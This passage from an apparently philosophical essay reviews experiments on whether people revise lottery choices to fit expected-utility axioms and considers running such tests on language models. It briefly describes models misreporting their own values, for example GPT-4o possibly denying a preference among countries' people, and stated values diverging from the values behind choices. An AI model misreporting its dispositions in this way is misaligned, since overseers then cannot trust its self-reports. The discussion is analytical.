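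The studies differ more in how they count people's behavior than in the behavior they found. Nielsen and Rehbeck count how many of the people who said they wanted to follow a rule corrected choices that broke it. Herweg and colleagues include everyone, so they also count people who never wanted the rule and people who gave it up. In both experiments, some people corrected their violations and others kept them. Neither experiment supports the expectation that anyone who understands the axioms will choose to obey them.

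### Whether abler people side with the axioms

If greater ability led minds towards the axioms, one might expect people who are better at checking their own thinking to more often revise their choices to fit the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment allows a rough test of this. Participants answered ten questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

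People with higher scores were slightly more likely to adopt independence in the first stage, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how well people understood the experiment. More surprisingly, when choices conflicted with independence in the last stage, people with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom 36 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom 17 per cent of the time. People with above-average scores changed their choices 27 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom 30 per cent of the time.

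The more reflective participants were about as likely to give up the axiom as to obey it, while the less reflective ones were twice as likely to obey it. People who gave up the axiom took an average of 41 seconds to make their first click, compared with 28 seconds for people who changed their choices to fit it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that quick responses often indicate strong preferences, so the less reflective participants may have liked the axiom more. Another possibility is that accepting the axiom's answer took less thought than rejecting it.

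One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and so changed them all to follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use axioms to help with difficult decisions. An axiom used this way settles a choice that the person's preferences had left open or nearly even, rather than revealing a preference that was there all along. Petersen's mule similarly settles on the hay by setting off towards it.

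These results are correlations from small gambles, and a score on ten puzzles is a narrow measure of ability. The results still count against a simple version of the claim that abler minds converge on the axioms, because people in this sample who were better at reflection were no more willing to revise their preferences toward what expected utility requires.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether able minds examine their values unprompted, because the researchers pointed out every conflict to the participants and paid them to consider it. Outside a laboratory, someone might make Allais's choices years apart and never compare them. To test for spontaneous reflection, researchers would have to leave the conflicts unmentioned and observe whether people looked for them.

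The participants also did not revise a final goal. They wanted money throughout, and changed how they dealt with risk in pursuing it. A person could agree with Savage about every gamble without asking what the money was for. The woman in Totschnig's example, who leaves politics for her family, reflects on her values in a fuller sense, but no comparable experiment could assign people to change their values in this way. People also reflect within a culture that teaches them to give reasons and praises them for being consistent, so their willingness to correct themselves may owe as much to upbringing as to general intelligence.

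### Applying the test to a language model

A researcher could put a language model through Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages by offering it rules, recording its choices between lotteries and then showing it where its choices conflict with the rules. The results would be harder to interpret than those from human subjects.

A language model learns from text that includes decision theory textbooks and many stories of people who thought hard and changed their minds. It may therefore approve of transitivity, or say that it has corrected an error, because that is how its training text usually answers such questions. Testing the model with reversed rules would help to detect whether it agrees with whatever it reads, but not whether it is repeating the standard opinion, which also rejects those rules. The model's later choices in unfamiliar situations, where the prompt did not mention any rule,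 would be better evidence.

Reporting one's own preferences accurately is also different from revising them. Suppose engineers train a model to recommend flights, and their examples lead it to treat an hour's delay as equivalent to £30. If the model later states that figure correctly without having read it anywhere, it has some information about its own dispositions. That information would be useful for reflection, just as a person has to know that she avoids risk before she can decide whether she is too cautious. But the model could go on recommending the same flights without ever evaluating whether £30 is the right figure.

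Models can also misreport their own values, as GPT-4o may do when it denies preferring one country's people. If such a model examined only its stated values, it would miss the ones that guide its choices. It might make its statements consistent while its choices stayed as inconsistent as before. Something similar happened with the people who accepted the independence axiom but violated it as often as everyone else.

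Even a real change of mind may not last. A person who sides with Savage can remember doing so the next time she faces a gamble, but when a language model revises its choices during a conversation, the trained connections that produced them stay the same. It will start a new conversation with its old preferences unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of what it decided. Developers can also train a model to say that it endorses its values on reflection. To find out whether this is more than a trained response, they would have to give the model both good reasons and equally fluent bad reasons against one of those values, and see whether only the good ones changed its later choices.
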